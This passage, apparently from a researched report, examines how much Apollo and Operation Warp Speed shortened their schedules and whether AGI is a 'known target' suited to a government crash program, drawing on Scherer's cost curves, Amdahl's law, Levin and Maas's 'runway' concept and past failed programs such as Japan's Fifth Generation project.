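Mueller knew how much he was risking. He later acknowledged that a failure would have ruined both Apollo and his own reputation, according to Missouri S&T's *George Mueller*, a profile by his old university. In Bangor Daily News' *George Mueller, NASA engineer who helped enable moon landing, dies at 97* (2015), he attributes some of his confidence to having no other way to meet the schedule, but that doesn't show the method was safe. The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. All three stages of the second had problems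 in April 1968, yet the third Saturn V carried a crew to the Moon.

An AI project could take a similar gamble by skipping some of the trial runs at intermediate sizes, which Berg and Ho suspected would slow down a government project. Mueller's engineers could at least fire their engines on the ground before risking a whole rocket. An AI project would need small tests that were equally informative, or a failed full-size run could lose more time than skipping the trials had saved.

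### The fire and the recovery

On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee died when fire broke out in their spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had planned to launch them on February 21. The first crewed Apollo flight began on October 11, 1968, almost 20 months late.

It is hard to say how far haste was to blame for the Apollo 1 fire. The review board found that the test conditions had been extremely hazardous and that the spacecraft suffered from poor design, workmanship and quality control. After an inspection in late 1965, Apollo's program director, Samuel Phillips, had warned North American Aviation that he had no substantial basis for confidence in its future performance. With more time, NASA might have stopped to fix the problems. But the astronaut Frank Borman, who served on the board, said that he would have entered the capsule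 that day without concern, so a slower program might have missed the danger too.

The fire, which killed three astronauts, seems to have delayed the landing much less than it delayed the first crewed flight. NASA managers had warned publicly before the fire that a landing attempt would be difficult before the second half of 1969. The lander was late and overweight, and the Saturn V's second stage had problems too. Engineers could redesign the spacecraft while work on those parts continued. If the managers' warning was realistic, the fire hardly changed the date of the landing.

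By the summer of 1968 the lander had become the main problem. NASA planned to test it in Earth orbit, then farther from Earth, then in orbit around the Moon, before attempting a landing. The first of these flights looked likely to slip from late 1968 to February or March 1969. In August George Low, who managed the spacecraft program, proposed sending the main spacecraft to the Moon without a lander while engineers continued to work on the lander.

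Apollo 8 flew that mission in December 1968. It replaced the planned test farther from Earth, which removed one more flight from the schedule. NASA was then flying missions two to three months apart, so dropping one probably saved about that much time. Mueller had worried that the public would see the mission as a reckless stunt if it failed. Low set July 8, 1969, as the launch date for the first landing attempt, and Apollo 11 landed on July 20.

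### What each extra month costs

Economists often draw the trade-off between time and cost as a curve that gets steeper as the schedule gets shorter, so that each further month saved costs more than the one before. Scherer derived such a curve from the cost of parallel approaches. Suppose a team has N ideas to try, each costing M dollars and failing with probability q. It spreads them evenly over T periods and stops after the first period that brings a success. The expected cost is:

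E(C) = (NM ÷ T) × (1 − q^N) ÷ (1 − q^(N/T))

In one of Scherer's cases there are 60 ideas, each costing $1,000 and having a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 95 percent whatever the schedule. The formula gives these costs:

| Periods allowed | Expected cost | Price of saving one more period |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $23,770 | |
| 5 | $24,900 | $1,130 |
| 4 | $26,660 | $1,760 |
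| 3 | $29,740 | $3,080 |
| 2 | $36,440 | $6,700 |
| 1 | $60,000 | $23,560 |

Saving the last period costs about 20 times as much as saving the first, because a team that tries everything at once pays for many ideas it would never have needed and can't learn from early failures. Haste adds more to the cost when the project needs a higher chance of success. Scherer found that doing everything in one period cost 4.3 times as much as spreading it over 25 periods for a 99 percent chance of success, but only 1.4 times as much for a 50 percent chance.

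This curve is theoretical, and Apollo provides too few figures to draw a real one. The best evidence comes from a dispute in 1962. Brainerd Holmes, Mueller's predecessor, wanted another $400 million that year, about a tenth of NASA's budget, and thought it might move the landing from late 1967 to 1966. NASA's administrator, James Webb, told Kennedy that the existing plan was vigorous but not a crash program, and that a 1966 landing would need a "crash, high-risk effort" and further large budget increases. He didn't say how large, so the cost of landing a year earlier is unknown. NASA missed even the 1967 target by more than a year and a half, so the extra money probably would not have made a 1966 landing possible.

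Wiesner thought that about $100 million of a smaller $326 million request could have an important effect on the schedule if NASA spent it soon to make sure the Saturn V was ready. He apparently expected the rest, more than two-thirds of the money, to do little to speed up the landing.

The forecast by Disher and Tischler does not fit the curve. They expected NASA to spend about $24 billion by the time it first attempted a landing in 1971. The whole program, including five more landings, cost $25.8 billion. NASA landed much sooner than they expected for roughly the same money, partly because it accepted more risk. A curve of time against cost does not include that risk.

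A government also can't decide how fast to go from the curve alone, because according to Scherer that depends on how much an earlier finish is worth. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union and told Webb that coming second to the Moon was "like being second any time". In April 1968 the CIA estimated that the Soviets would attempt a landing no earlier than late 1971, and more likely in 1972. Apollo could probably have taken two years longer and still won, but nobody knew that when NASA made its most expensive commitments.

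### Artemis, the slower return

Artemis, NASA's current program to return astronauts to the Moon, has a similar goal to Apollo's and a much smaller budget. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) measures the program from 2017, when a presidential directive made the Moon the center of American space policy.

| | Apollo | Artemis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to go | May 1961 | 2017 |
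| First landing | July 1969 | 2028 (planned) |
| Time taken | 8 years | About 11 years |
| Cost to first landing, in 2025 dollars | $290 billion | $105 billion (projected) |
| Yearly spending, in 2025 dollars | $42 billion at its peak | $6 billion on average so far |

If Artemis lands on time, Apollo will have been about three years faster at nearly three times the cost. An on-time landing is far from certain. Artemis III was once planned as the first landing, but it will now carry four astronauts to low Earth orbit to practice docking with commercial landers. Aerospace America (2026) reports in *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* that the mission is on track for mid-2027, although *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (Wall, 2026) notes that NASA has not announced a firm launch date. In October, NASA and its contractors were still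 aiming for a 2028 landing (Beckinger, 2026, *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions*).

The starting date matters for Artemis too. The Planetary Society's *Apollo vs. Artemis Spending* also gives a figure of about $105 billion, but this is what NASA had spent by the first attempt to launch a crew. It includes spending on the Artemis rocket and capsule from their beginnings, before 2017. On that basis, Artemis is slower and more expensive than it appears in the table.

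The comparison cannot show how Apollo would have gone on a smaller budget, because the two programs differ in more than budget size. Artemis engineers know that a landing is possible and can buy rockets and landers from a commercial industry that did not exist in 1961, which should make them faster. Other differences slow them down. NASA now wants a lasting base on the Moon and is less willing to risk astronauts' lives than it was in the 1960s. Artemis had no rival to beat for most of its history, and Dreier points out that its funding stayed flat whatever problems it faced. NASA also lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025.

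### How many years Apollo saved

Apollo 11 landed more than a year and a half later than NASA's 1967 target, but that target was a guess about how fast a crash program could go. We can estimate the time saved by supposing that Congress had supported a Moon landing from May 1961 but given NASA half as much money each year. If the landing had cost the same in total, it would have taken 196 months instead of 98, and Apollo 11 would have landed in 1977. Scherer's curve suggests that a slower program would have been cheaper. If it had cost a third less, it would have taken 131 months, and Apollo 11 would have landed in the spring of 1972.

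The earlier date is probably about as early as was feasible. Disher and Tischler expected a first attempt in late 1971 even with Apollo's generous funding, and a program with half the money would have been unlikely to beat that. The later date does not account for the possibility that Congress would have lost patience before 1977.

Apollo saved an estimated three to eight years compared with a slower, steadily funded program, a compression factor of about 1.4 to 2.0. Money probably accounts for much of this, but lunar orbit rendezvous and all-up testing may each have saved a year or so, and neither needed a bigger budget. The estimate assumes that someone would have kept paying for the slower program. Eisenhower had refused to, and nobody has landed on the Moon since December 1972, so without Kennedy's decision the first landing might have come decades later or not at all.

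## Operation Warp Speed and manufacturing before approval

Americans began receiving Covid-19 vaccines outside clinical trials on December 14, 2020, seven months after the government announced Operation Warp Speed. In *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues credit the program with cutting vaccine development from the usual ten years to ten months, a factor of 12. Laye's call for a Warp Speed for AI relies on the same achievement. But much of the speed came from earlier research, the companies' own efforts, and high infection rates, which allowed the trials to produce results quickly. The program seems to have done little to speed up the first authorized vaccine, but considerably more to increase the supply of doses in the following months.

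### The usual ten years

Vaccine developers normally finish most of one stage before they pay for the next. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit of the program, describes the usual order:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Exploratory research | Scientists choose a target, such as a protein on the virus, and design a vaccine |
| Preclinical studies | They test it on cells and animals |
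| Phase 1 trial | Usually fewer than 100 healthy volunteers take it, mainly to check safety |
| Phase 2 trial | Dozens to hundreds take it, to study short-term side effects and signs of effectiveness |
| Phase 3 trial | Hundreds to thousands take part, to measure protection and find less common side effects |
| Review | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the data and the manufacturing process |
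| Large-scale manufacture | The company expands production |

Waiting until the trials end to build a factory protects a company's money. The later stages of development cost the most, and most candidates never reach the end. Among those with sponsors outside the drug industry, fewer than 7 percent get from development to a license. A factory built during the trials would probably be wasted, but waiting to build it means patients get the product later.

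### What changed in 2020

All six companies in the program tested their vaccines on small groups of people before starting large trials, as they normally would. They saved time by starting stages early and waiting less between them.

At least half of the companies began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. They either relied on data from other vaccines made with the same underlying technology or ran the animal studies alongside the human trials. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. One company told GAO that it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before moving to phase 3. In 2020, the review took three weeks.

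The FDA also reviewed data as they arrived, without waiting for a complete application. In one case it issued guidance in two weeks instead of the typical year. It could grant an emergency authorization once half of the trial's participants had been followed for at least two months, whereas an application for a full license typically includes at least six months of safety data.

Companies manufactured vaccines on a large scale before they knew whether the vaccines worked. By January 2021, five of the six companies had started commercial-scale production, although only two had authorization. Supplies were hard to get, and one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week. The government gave 18 supply contracts priority under the Defense Production Act, sped up visas for foreign technicians, and had the Army Corps of Engineers oversee factory expansions.

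These changes did not all move risk from companies to the government:

| Change | What could go wrong | Who bore the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping trial phases | A company runs a large trial of a vaccine that earlier data would have ruled out | The government, where it paid for the trial |
| At-risk production | The vaccine fails and the doses are worthless | The government, where it paid for production |
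| Advance purchase | The vaccine works but demand has disappeared | The government, although the company still lost if the vaccine failed |
| Priority ratings | Other products arrive late | The suppliers' other customers |
| Continuous review and emergency authorization | Officials waste time on failures, or a late side effect appears | The government and the public |

### Paying for attempts or for success

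Companies had little reason to build enough capacity on their own, because political pressure kept prices far below what an early dose was worth. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) estimates the value of raising the world's vaccine capacity in January 2021 from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year (a course is all the doses one person needs). The extra capacity was worth $1.75 trillion to society but only about $30 billion in revenue to manufacturers, at $15 a dose.

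A government can close this gap with push or pull funding. Push funding pays a company's costs whether or not it succeeds, while pull funding pays only for success, for example through an order for doses that takes effect once the product is authorized.

D'Souza and colleagues show why pull funding alone can be expensive. Suppose two companies each need $1 billion to develop a vaccine. One has a 50 percent chance of success and the other 10 percent. The weaker company needs a $10 billion reward for success to break even on average. If the government offers that reward to both, it can expect to pay $10 billion × (0.5 + 0.1), or $6 billion. Paying both companies' costs directly would take $2 billion.

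Push funding may lead a company to exaggerate its costs or take the money for a hopeless project. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommended covering most of the costs directly and letting the company earn the rest by delivering the vaccine. Operation Warp Speed used both kinds of funding for every company except Pfizer, which accepted only an order for doses.

### Research before the program

The program had a late start compared with the vaccines it supported.

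| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic code and begin designing vaccines |
| March 2020 | The first human trials begin |
| May 15, 2020 | The government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| July 27, 2020 | Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech both start phase 3 |
| December 11, 2020 | The FDA authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
| December 18, 2020 | The FDA authorizes the Moderna vaccine |

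Operation Warp Speed was announced four months into the eleven-month period between the release of the virus's genetic code and the first vaccine authorization. The government had already begun investing in private vaccine developers on March 30, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The White House Prepared for a Pandemic*. It is debatable whether those investments were part of the program, but even they came after the first vaccines had been designed.

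Earlier research allowed scientists to design a vaccine within weeks. The Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Tiny particles of fat carry the mRNA into the body's cells, which then make the virus's spike protein, and the immune system learns to recognize it. Researchers could write the instructions once they had the virus's genetic code, without having to grow the virus.

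Publicly funded scientists had spent the previous decade studying coronaviruses, how to stabilize their proteins, and how to deliver mRNA. No mRNA vaccine had been licensed, but D'Souza and colleagues estimate that just before the pandemic the technology was at about level 6 or 7 on a nine-level readiness scale, which runs from basic research to a product in use. They conclude that the program could not have delivered so quickly without the earlier research. Some of that work would have been part of the ten years it usually takes to develop a vaccine.

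### Waiting for people to fall ill

In a phase 3 vaccine trial, researchers give half the volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo, then wait for enough of them to catch the disease. In Pfizer's trial of more than 43,000 people, 162 of the first 170 cases were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases (1 − 8 ÷ 162).

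The wait depends mainly on how common the disease is. If each group has n people, a share r of unvaccinated people fall ill each month, and the vaccine prevents a share E of cases, then the expected time to collect C cases is:

months = C ÷ (n × r × (2 − E))

Suppose each group has 20,000 people, the vaccine prevents 95 percent of cases and the trial needs 170 cases. The wait is about two months if 0.4 percent of unvaccinated people fall ill each month, and about eight months if 0.1 percent do. Doubling the number of volunteers would cut the eight months to four. Money can therefore shorten this step by paying for a larger trial, but each further month saved takes many more volunteers. Deliberately infecting volunteers would have avoided the wait, but none of the program's companies did this.

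Infections in the United States surged in the autumn of 2020, and by mid-November Pfizer's trial had recorded 170 cases. It had also just reached the two months of safety follow-up that the FDA required. More money could not have shortened that follow-up or the three weeks between the first and second doses. With infections so common, a larger trial would have saved little or no time. If the virus had been rare that autumn, Pfizer, with the same budget, might have waited until well into 2021 for a result.

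### Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech

The Moderna and Pfizer vaccines offer the best test of what the government's development money achieved, because both use mRNA and both entered phase 3 on the same day. Moderna took federal development money, including a $483 million contract that President Trump mentioned in a speech transcribed in Grabien's *President Trump*. Pfizer refused such funding and instead signed a $1.95 billion agreement to supply 100 million doses, or $19.50 a dose. Its German partner, BioNTech, also took no U.S. development money, though it later received some from the German government.

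The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine a week before Moderna's. The dosing schedules could account for the whole gap, since Pfizer's second dose comes 21 days after the first and Moderna's comes after 28, so the difference in funding probably doesn't explain it. More importantly, Pfizer finished at least as quickly without American development money as Moderna did with it.

Moderna might not have been as fast on its own. Pfizer is one of the world's largest drug companies and could pay for an enormous trial and new production lines itself. Moderna was a small company with no product on the market, and D'Souza and colleagues doubt that it could have raised enough money in time. Public money can therefore save a lot of time at one company and almost none at another, so anyone proposing to subsidize AI development would need to know whether the companies receiving the money could fund the work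 as quickly themselves.

Pfizer also depended partly on the program. The order guaranteed it a customer before phase 3 began, and it benefited from the FDA's faster guidance and review. But Pfizer would have had other customers, since governments around the world were ordering vaccines, and the FDA could have sped up its work without a program to pay for factories.

Pfizer's supply of doses was less impressive than its trial. It had expected to deliver 40 million doses in 2020 but delivered about half that. Ahuja and colleagues note that Pfizer built factories at its own risk, but not enough to serve the world in 2021. Pfizer argued that earlier investment in its supply chain could have increased capacity sooner.

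### Six candidates

About two weeks before the official announcement, Jacobs and Armstrong (2020), in *The U.S. has a new plan to fast-track a COVID-19 vaccine*, were already describing the program as a "Manhattan Project-style effort". Robert Kadlec, one of its architects, later confirmed that the Manhattan Project had been the model. Like Groves, the program's leaders backed several methods at once. They chose two vaccines from each of three platforms, and GAO rated each vaccine's progress on the nine-level scale in January 2021:

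| Company | Platform | Level | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | 8 | Authorization in December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 8 | Authorization in December 2020 |
| AstraZeneca | Harmless virus carrying a gene | 7 | No authorization |
| Janssen | Harmless virus carrying a gene | 7 | Authorization in February 2021, with later limits because of a rare side effect |
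| Novavax | Purified protein | 6 | Authorization in July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Purified protein | 6 | No authorization |

Manufacturing can delay a vaccine, as it did for Novavax. The company was already running phase 3 trials but got a low rating because it had not finished scaling up and checking its production process. Its vaccine reached Americans 19 months after the first two. Manufacturing also caused some of AstraZeneca's problems, since differences between its factories led to errors in its trials.

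The two purified-protein vaccines used the only one of the three platforms that already had licensed vaccines, and they were the slowest. Few people expected this. In August 2020 Ahuja and colleagues estimated a vaccine's chance of success by multiplying four probabilities, because a failure at any level would be fatal:

| What has to go right | mRNA vaccine in phase 3 | Virus-based vaccine in phase 3 |
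|---|---|---|
| Some vaccine against Covid-19 is possible | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The platform works | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The particular version of the platform works | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The individual vaccine works and the company can make it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of success | 21.6% | 28.8% |

In this model, the four vaccines with the best individual chances would have a 74.3 percent chance of producing at least one success if their failures were independent. But three of them used the same platform, an inactivated virus, which lowered the chance to 63.1 percent. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine that was less likely to succeed on its own raised it to 65.8 percent. Like plutonium in the Manhattan Project, an mRNA vaccine was worth backing because, if it failed, it would probably be for different reasons than the other candidates.

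The model turned out to be too pessimistic. By January 2021, only one vaccine with substantial investment had definitely failed worldwide. Australia had ordered 51 million doses of it for $1 billion before researchers found that it could cause false positives on HIV tests.

### What early production saved

The time saved by at-risk production follows from two durations. Let M be the months needed to build up manufacturing and A the months until approval. A company that waits for approval has large-scale production after A + M months. A company that starts both at once has it after A or M months, whichever is longer. The saving is therefore the shorter of the two:

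months saved = min(M, A)

If production takes six months to build up and approval is nine months away, starting now saves six months. If approval is only three months away, starting now saves three. Ahuja and colleagues state this rule backwards in their appendix, but their estimates follow the correct version. Starting early enough matters as much as having the money, because a government that begins paying just before approval saves almost no time.

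Early in 2020, approval seemed more than six months away, and companies thought six months an aggressive schedule for building up production. On those figures at-risk production could save six months. For their main estimate of the program's effect, published in February 2021, Ahuja and colleagues assumed three:

| Capacity paid for before approval | Vaccination of Americans complete | Benefit to the United States |
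|---|---|---|
| None | October 2021 | None |
| Actual amount | July 2021 | $390 billion |
| Amount they recommended | March 2021 | $557 billion |

The economists assumed the three-month gap between July and October, then calculated what it was worth. They considered the assumption cautious, because a company that waited for approval would have needed to build up production very quickly to be only three months late. They also had a stake in the answer, because they had urged governments to spend more on this kind of production.

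The estimate covers all production before approval, including production that Pfizer funded itself. It therefore overstates the program's contribution if the true saving was three months, but could understate it if the true saving was closer to six.

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in summer 2020 that getting vaccines to the public one month sooner would be worth $155 billion, and that having a vaccine by January 1, 2021, would be worth nearly $2.4 trillion. The White House's *Operation Warp Speed Delivers Best Early Vaccination Rate of the G20* repeats both figures without giving the Council's assumptions about deaths, lost output or when a vaccine would otherwise have arrived. If every month were worth the same, $2.4 trillion would correspond to about 15 months, and the vaccine would otherwise have come in the spring of 2022. The Council may not have valued every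 month equally, since a month at the height of a pandemic is worth more than a month near its end.

Ahuja and colleagues estimated a similar monthly value, about $130 billion. They valued an American life at $7 million, counted each death as the loss of ten years out of 71, and assumed that treatments and other measures would already have prevented half of the harm. They later called that last assumption too optimistic, so their figure is probably too low.

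If each month of earlier vaccination was worth $155 billion, the program's $18 billion budget would pay for itself by bringing vaccination forward about four days. Kadlec and another official put its spending at $26 billion to $30 billion, which would take about six days to recoup. The program was almost certainly worth the money, but it could have been a bargain while saving only a few weeks, so its enormous benefits aren't evidence that it saved a lot of time.

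### The first authorization

The program's official goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The first doses were available a few weeks early, but that deadline, like NASA's 1967 target, already assumed a crash program.

Other countries give a more useful comparison, and they suggest that somebody would have had a vaccine around the end of 2020 without Operation Warp Speed. Britain began vaccinating people with the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine a week before the United States did. China approved a vaccine from Sinopharm, a state-owned company with no American funding, at the end of December. The British and Chinese efforts were also urgent and state-backed, so they don't show how long an ordinary vaccine would have taken.

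The program probably brought the first American authorization forward by zero to two months. The gain is zero if Pfizer would have run the same trial for its other customers and the FDA would have worked just as fast, and up to two months if both the trial and the FDA would have been somewhat slower. A two-month gain would give a compression factor of about 1.2, counting from January 2020.

The program was still useful as insurance. If Pfizer's vaccine had failed, Moderna's would have been available only a week later. Without federal money, Moderna might have been months behind, leaving the country with no vaccine in the meantime. Nobody could have known in May 2020 that this insurance would turn out to be unnecessary.

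### The doses that followed

The program supplied far fewer doses than promised. Lee reported in *Health Care Briefing* that officials had talked of 100 million doses by the end of 2020. On December 30 the White House (2020) said it had allocated nearly 20 million first doses to the states. By January 31 Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March.

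Even so, if both companies had waited for authorization before building up production, as is usual, they would have had hardly any doses in January, and large supplies would have come between March and June at the earliest.

Some of this early supply would have existed without the program because Pfizer paid for its own factories. Assuming that Moderna had supplied nothing gives a rough estimate of the program's share. Pfizer owed 100 million of the 200 million doses due by the end of March, and in December it agreed to deliver another 100 million by the end of July. With Pfizer alone, the United States would have waited until the end of July, four months longer, for its 200 millionth dose. The difference was probably smaller, because Pfizer sped up its deliveries in the spring and Moderna might have found some money elsewhere.

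A saving of two to four months therefore seems reasonable for the bulk supply of vaccines. That is a compression factor of about 1.2 to 1.4 for the period from the program's announcement to the end of March 2021. In the Mercatus Center's *Vaccinations and the Economic Recovery in 2021*, the economist Alex Tabarrok, who had advised the White House on vaccine incentives, similarly gives the program a significant fraction of the credit for the 2021 vaccine supply, but "certainly not all" of it.

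## Whether AGI is a known target, and what happened to crash programs without one

When Operation Warp Speed began, scientists knew what a working vaccine would do and which steps usually led to one. The planners of the Manhattan Project, wartime radar and Apollo also knew fairly clearly what they were trying to build. Most proposals for an AGI crash program assume that AGI is the same kind of target. If it isn't, extra money could pay for a lot of work without bringing AGI any closer.

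### Three tests

Calling a target "known" can mean three different things:

- Recognition: people can tell when they have succeeded.
- Possibility: they have good evidence that success is possible.
- Route: they can divide the remaining work into problems that specialists know how to attack.

| Program | Recognition | Possibility | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A nuclear explosion | Strong theory by 1941, but no chain reaction until December 1942 | Several ways to make fuel, all with unsolved problems |
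| Microwave radar | A set that finds ships and aircraft | Long-wave radar already worked | Clear once the British had the magnetron |
| Apollo | Astronauts land on the Moon and return | NASA saw no need for a breakthrough | Three ways to get there, until NASA chose one in 1962 |
| Operation Warp Speed | Fewer cases among vaccinated volunteers | Likely, with odds of 90 percent by one estimate | A standard series of trials |

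All four programs easily passed the recognition test, but their results on the other two tests were less clear. In late 1942, the Manhattan Project's scientists knew only to within a factor of ten how much fuel a bomb needed. A crash program can evidently start with large uncertainties, as long as they are specific enough for a manager to assign people to work on them.

### The runway

Levin and Maas give the fullest account of the route test in their 2020 paper *Roadmap to a Roadmap*. To tell when AGI is one Manhattan Project away, they propose looking for a "runway", the period that begins once scientists have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and can state the remaining questions clearly.

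Levin and Maas called a crash program at that stage a sprint. It would spend about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, as the Manhattan Project and Apollo did at their peaks. For the United States in 2020, that was roughly $80 billion. The Human Genome Project spent about $400 million a year in comparable dollars. Levin and Maas thought private companies could not afford a sprint, and that it would cut a schedule of ten years or more to about three and a half, like the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, like Apollo.

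Those two figures are how long the historical programs took, so they don't show how much time a sprint would save. Cutting ten years to three and a half requires a compression factor of 2.9, while the Manhattan Project's factor was probably between 1.3 and 2.1.

To show why timing matters, Levin and Maas imagined the US government spending heavily on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932. Whether it spent 0.4, 4 or 40 percent of GDP, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had discovered fission yet, so nobody could have listed the tasks to fund, such as enriching uranium or designing explosives.

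This argument is convincing about the bomb, but it doesn't show that money would have been useless in 1932. Grants to many small laboratories might have led to an earlier discovery of fission. Even that is uncertain, because Enrico Fermi's team in Rome probably split uranium in 1934 but misinterpreted the results.

Levin and Maas explained the difference between 1932 and 1942 by surface area, which is how far people can divide a problem into parts and work on them at the same time. A government can "buy progress" on a problem with a large surface area, but a problem with a small one may need a series of insights, each building on the last, and hiring thousands of researchers will not produce them much faster.

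A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law makes this more precise. Let f be the share of the remaining schedule that extra people and equipment can divide, and let k be the factor by which a program increases its resources. If the divisible work speeds up in proportion and the rest doesn't speed up at all, then:

T with = T without × (1 − f + f ÷ k)

For a problem that would otherwise take ten years, the results are:

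| Share of the schedule that can be divided | Ten times the resources | 100 times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9.1 years | 9.0 years |
| 50 percent | 5.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 90 percent | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |

The share of the work that can be done in parallel matters far more than the size of the budget. For ten times the resources to cut a ten-year schedule to three and a half years, about 72 percent of that schedule would have to be work that can be done in parallel. Nobody knows what the share is for AGI.

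In 2020, Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AGI would have a runway but that the field had not reached it, because basic discoveries about intelligence were still missing. They also described two other possibilities. The field might already be on the runway, in which case companies could reach AGI by training larger versions of models like OpenAI's GPT-3 on more data, and a government that realized this could get there well before OpenAI. Or there might be no runway, which would leave a crash program with little to speed up. Research would continue at its usual pace until one last discovery, cheap to apply, suddenly made AGI possible on existing computers.

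They suggested six signs that the field was approaching the runway. The most important is a set of sub-problems whose solutions would together produce AGI. The others are a known relationship between resources and results, progress that depends more on equipment than on rare talent, several approaches to each obstacle, quick feedback from experiments, and the behavior of companies and governments.

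In 2020, the last of these was evidence against a runway. No AI lab was getting even several billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. Levin and Maas reasoned that if any lab could make a convincing case that AGI was close, rich investors would already be funding it. By the same logic, a lab that suddenly attracted vastly more money would probably have found a productive way to use it.

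By this measure, the field reached the runway some time ago. On the sales trend that Berg and Ho extended, American buyers add about $230 billion of Nvidia hardware a year, nearly three times the budget of Levin and Maas's sprint. But this spending is a weaker signal than it looks. A company can make money from AI that falls well short of AGI, so its spending shows that it expects customers, and it may also be copying its rivals. If the field has in fact reached the runway, private companies have already started the sprint, which leaves less for a government to add.

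### Objections from the history of science

A year earlier, the historian of science Martin and the philosopher Halina had argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the comparison with the atomic bomb was altogether a bad one. They were responding to a wave of calls for crash programs. A former research manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had said that building an AI system as competent as a three-year-old would probably take a Manhattan Project.

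Two of their five objections concern the target. They argued that physicists had done the hard scientific work for the bomb before 1942, whereas nobody understood the principles behind intelligence. They also argued that building the bomb was a narrow technical problem with an obvious test of success, whereas researchers did not agree on how they would recognize AGI.

The other three concern the circumstances. Refugees from Europe had given the United States an unusual concentration of expert physicists, and the war put most of them to work on one goal. The funding was enormous, and fear of a German bomb made everyone hurry.

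The objection about funding is out of date. In 2019 Martin and Halina could say that no AI project came close to the Manhattan Project's budget, and that such sums usually required a wealthy state at war. The objection about expertise still holds, because the leading researchers work for competing companies. Urgency is harder to judge, because the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted a race, but several lab leaders have since asked for a slower pace.

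Martin and Halina somewhat overstated how settled the science of the bomb was, as the failure of the plutonium gun in 1944 showed. But the failure was a specific problem in a well-understood area of physics, which supports their main point.

They thought AI was more like the electrical grid, which grew piece by piece, began in the private sector and gradually changed many existing systems. The comparison describes how AI products spread well, but it is little help in estimating how soon a laboratory could build a more capable model. A grid also has no completion date that a crash program could bring forward.

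### Remembered because they worked

Levin and Maas doubted that AGI would arrive without a runway, mainly because the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider and LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, all succeeded through large-scale engineering. They saw no reason to expect AGI to be different. But these projects are on the list because they succeeded. A goal that depended on an unpredictable discovery would rarely have become a megaproject, and if it had, few people would now cite it as a precedent.

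The four programs that AGI forecasters usually cite have the same problem, which also affects estimates of the time saved. Suppose a successful program saves three years and a premature one saves nothing. If nine sprints out of ten are premature, as Levin and Maas conceded they might be, the average program would save 3.6 months. It could save less, because a premature program may tie up good researchers on the wrong method. A forecaster who bases a three-year estimate on a famous success needs to multiply it by the chance that the next program will succeed.

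Looking only at successes also makes it hard to tell which conditions mattered. All four successful programs had a recognizable goal, but they also had generous funding, a government eager to buy the result, and either a feared rival or a national emergency. Programs that lacked one of these conditions are more informative. The four programs below were also hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

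| Program | Aim | Money | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States | Machine intelligence for the armed forces | About $100 million a year | 1983–1993 | No general machine intelligence |
| Fifth Generation project, Japan | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | About $400 million in total | 1982–1992 | Working prototypes that few companies wanted |
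| Federal energy research, United States | Clean, affordable and reliable energy | $118 billion in 2008 dollars | 1974–2008 | Less success than the Manhattan Project or Apollo |
| Uranium project, Germany | Possible uses of nuclear fission | About 10 million marks | 1939–1945 | No bomb and no self-sustaining reactor |

### Two early attempts at machine intelligence

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project to overtake the American computer industry. Its engineers planned machines with many processors working in parallel, which would use logic to draw conclusions from large stores of facts. They hoped these machines would eventually understand ordinary language. The engineers built parallel computers that worked, but had no way to get from these to anything like human reasoning. Ordinary computers also improved so quickly that manufacturers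 had little use for specialized ones.

DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative partly in response to Japan. It hoped to produce a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. Levin and Maas describe the program as an attempt at what people now call AGI, made with a very primitive understanding of what AGI would involve. They say DARPA wrongly believed it was on the "runway", their term for the stage when the path to AGI is clear enough that a crash program could greatly speed up its development.

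Even a much larger budget would not have let DARPA take the route that AI companies later took, which depends on huge amounts of computing. In the early 1980s, AI was roughly where the atomic bomb was in 1932. DARPA's $100 million a year was less than a hundredth of Apollo's peak share of GDP. Matching that share in 1985 would have taken about $17 billion, enough to buy roughly 1,400 Cray-2 supercomputers, the fastest machines of the day. Together they would have had less than a hundredth of the speed of one H100 chip.

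These two projects also show that another government's spending can be weak evidence that a goal is achievable. Levin and Maas expected that once a government believed it could sprint to AGI, it would assume its rivals could too, and would start at once even if it was unsure about the science. Something similar happened in the 1980s, when Japan's investment helped persuade American officials that machine intelligence was within reach. Both governments were spending on the same mistaken idea, so the second program added little evidence that the idea was right.

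### Energy research after the oil embargo

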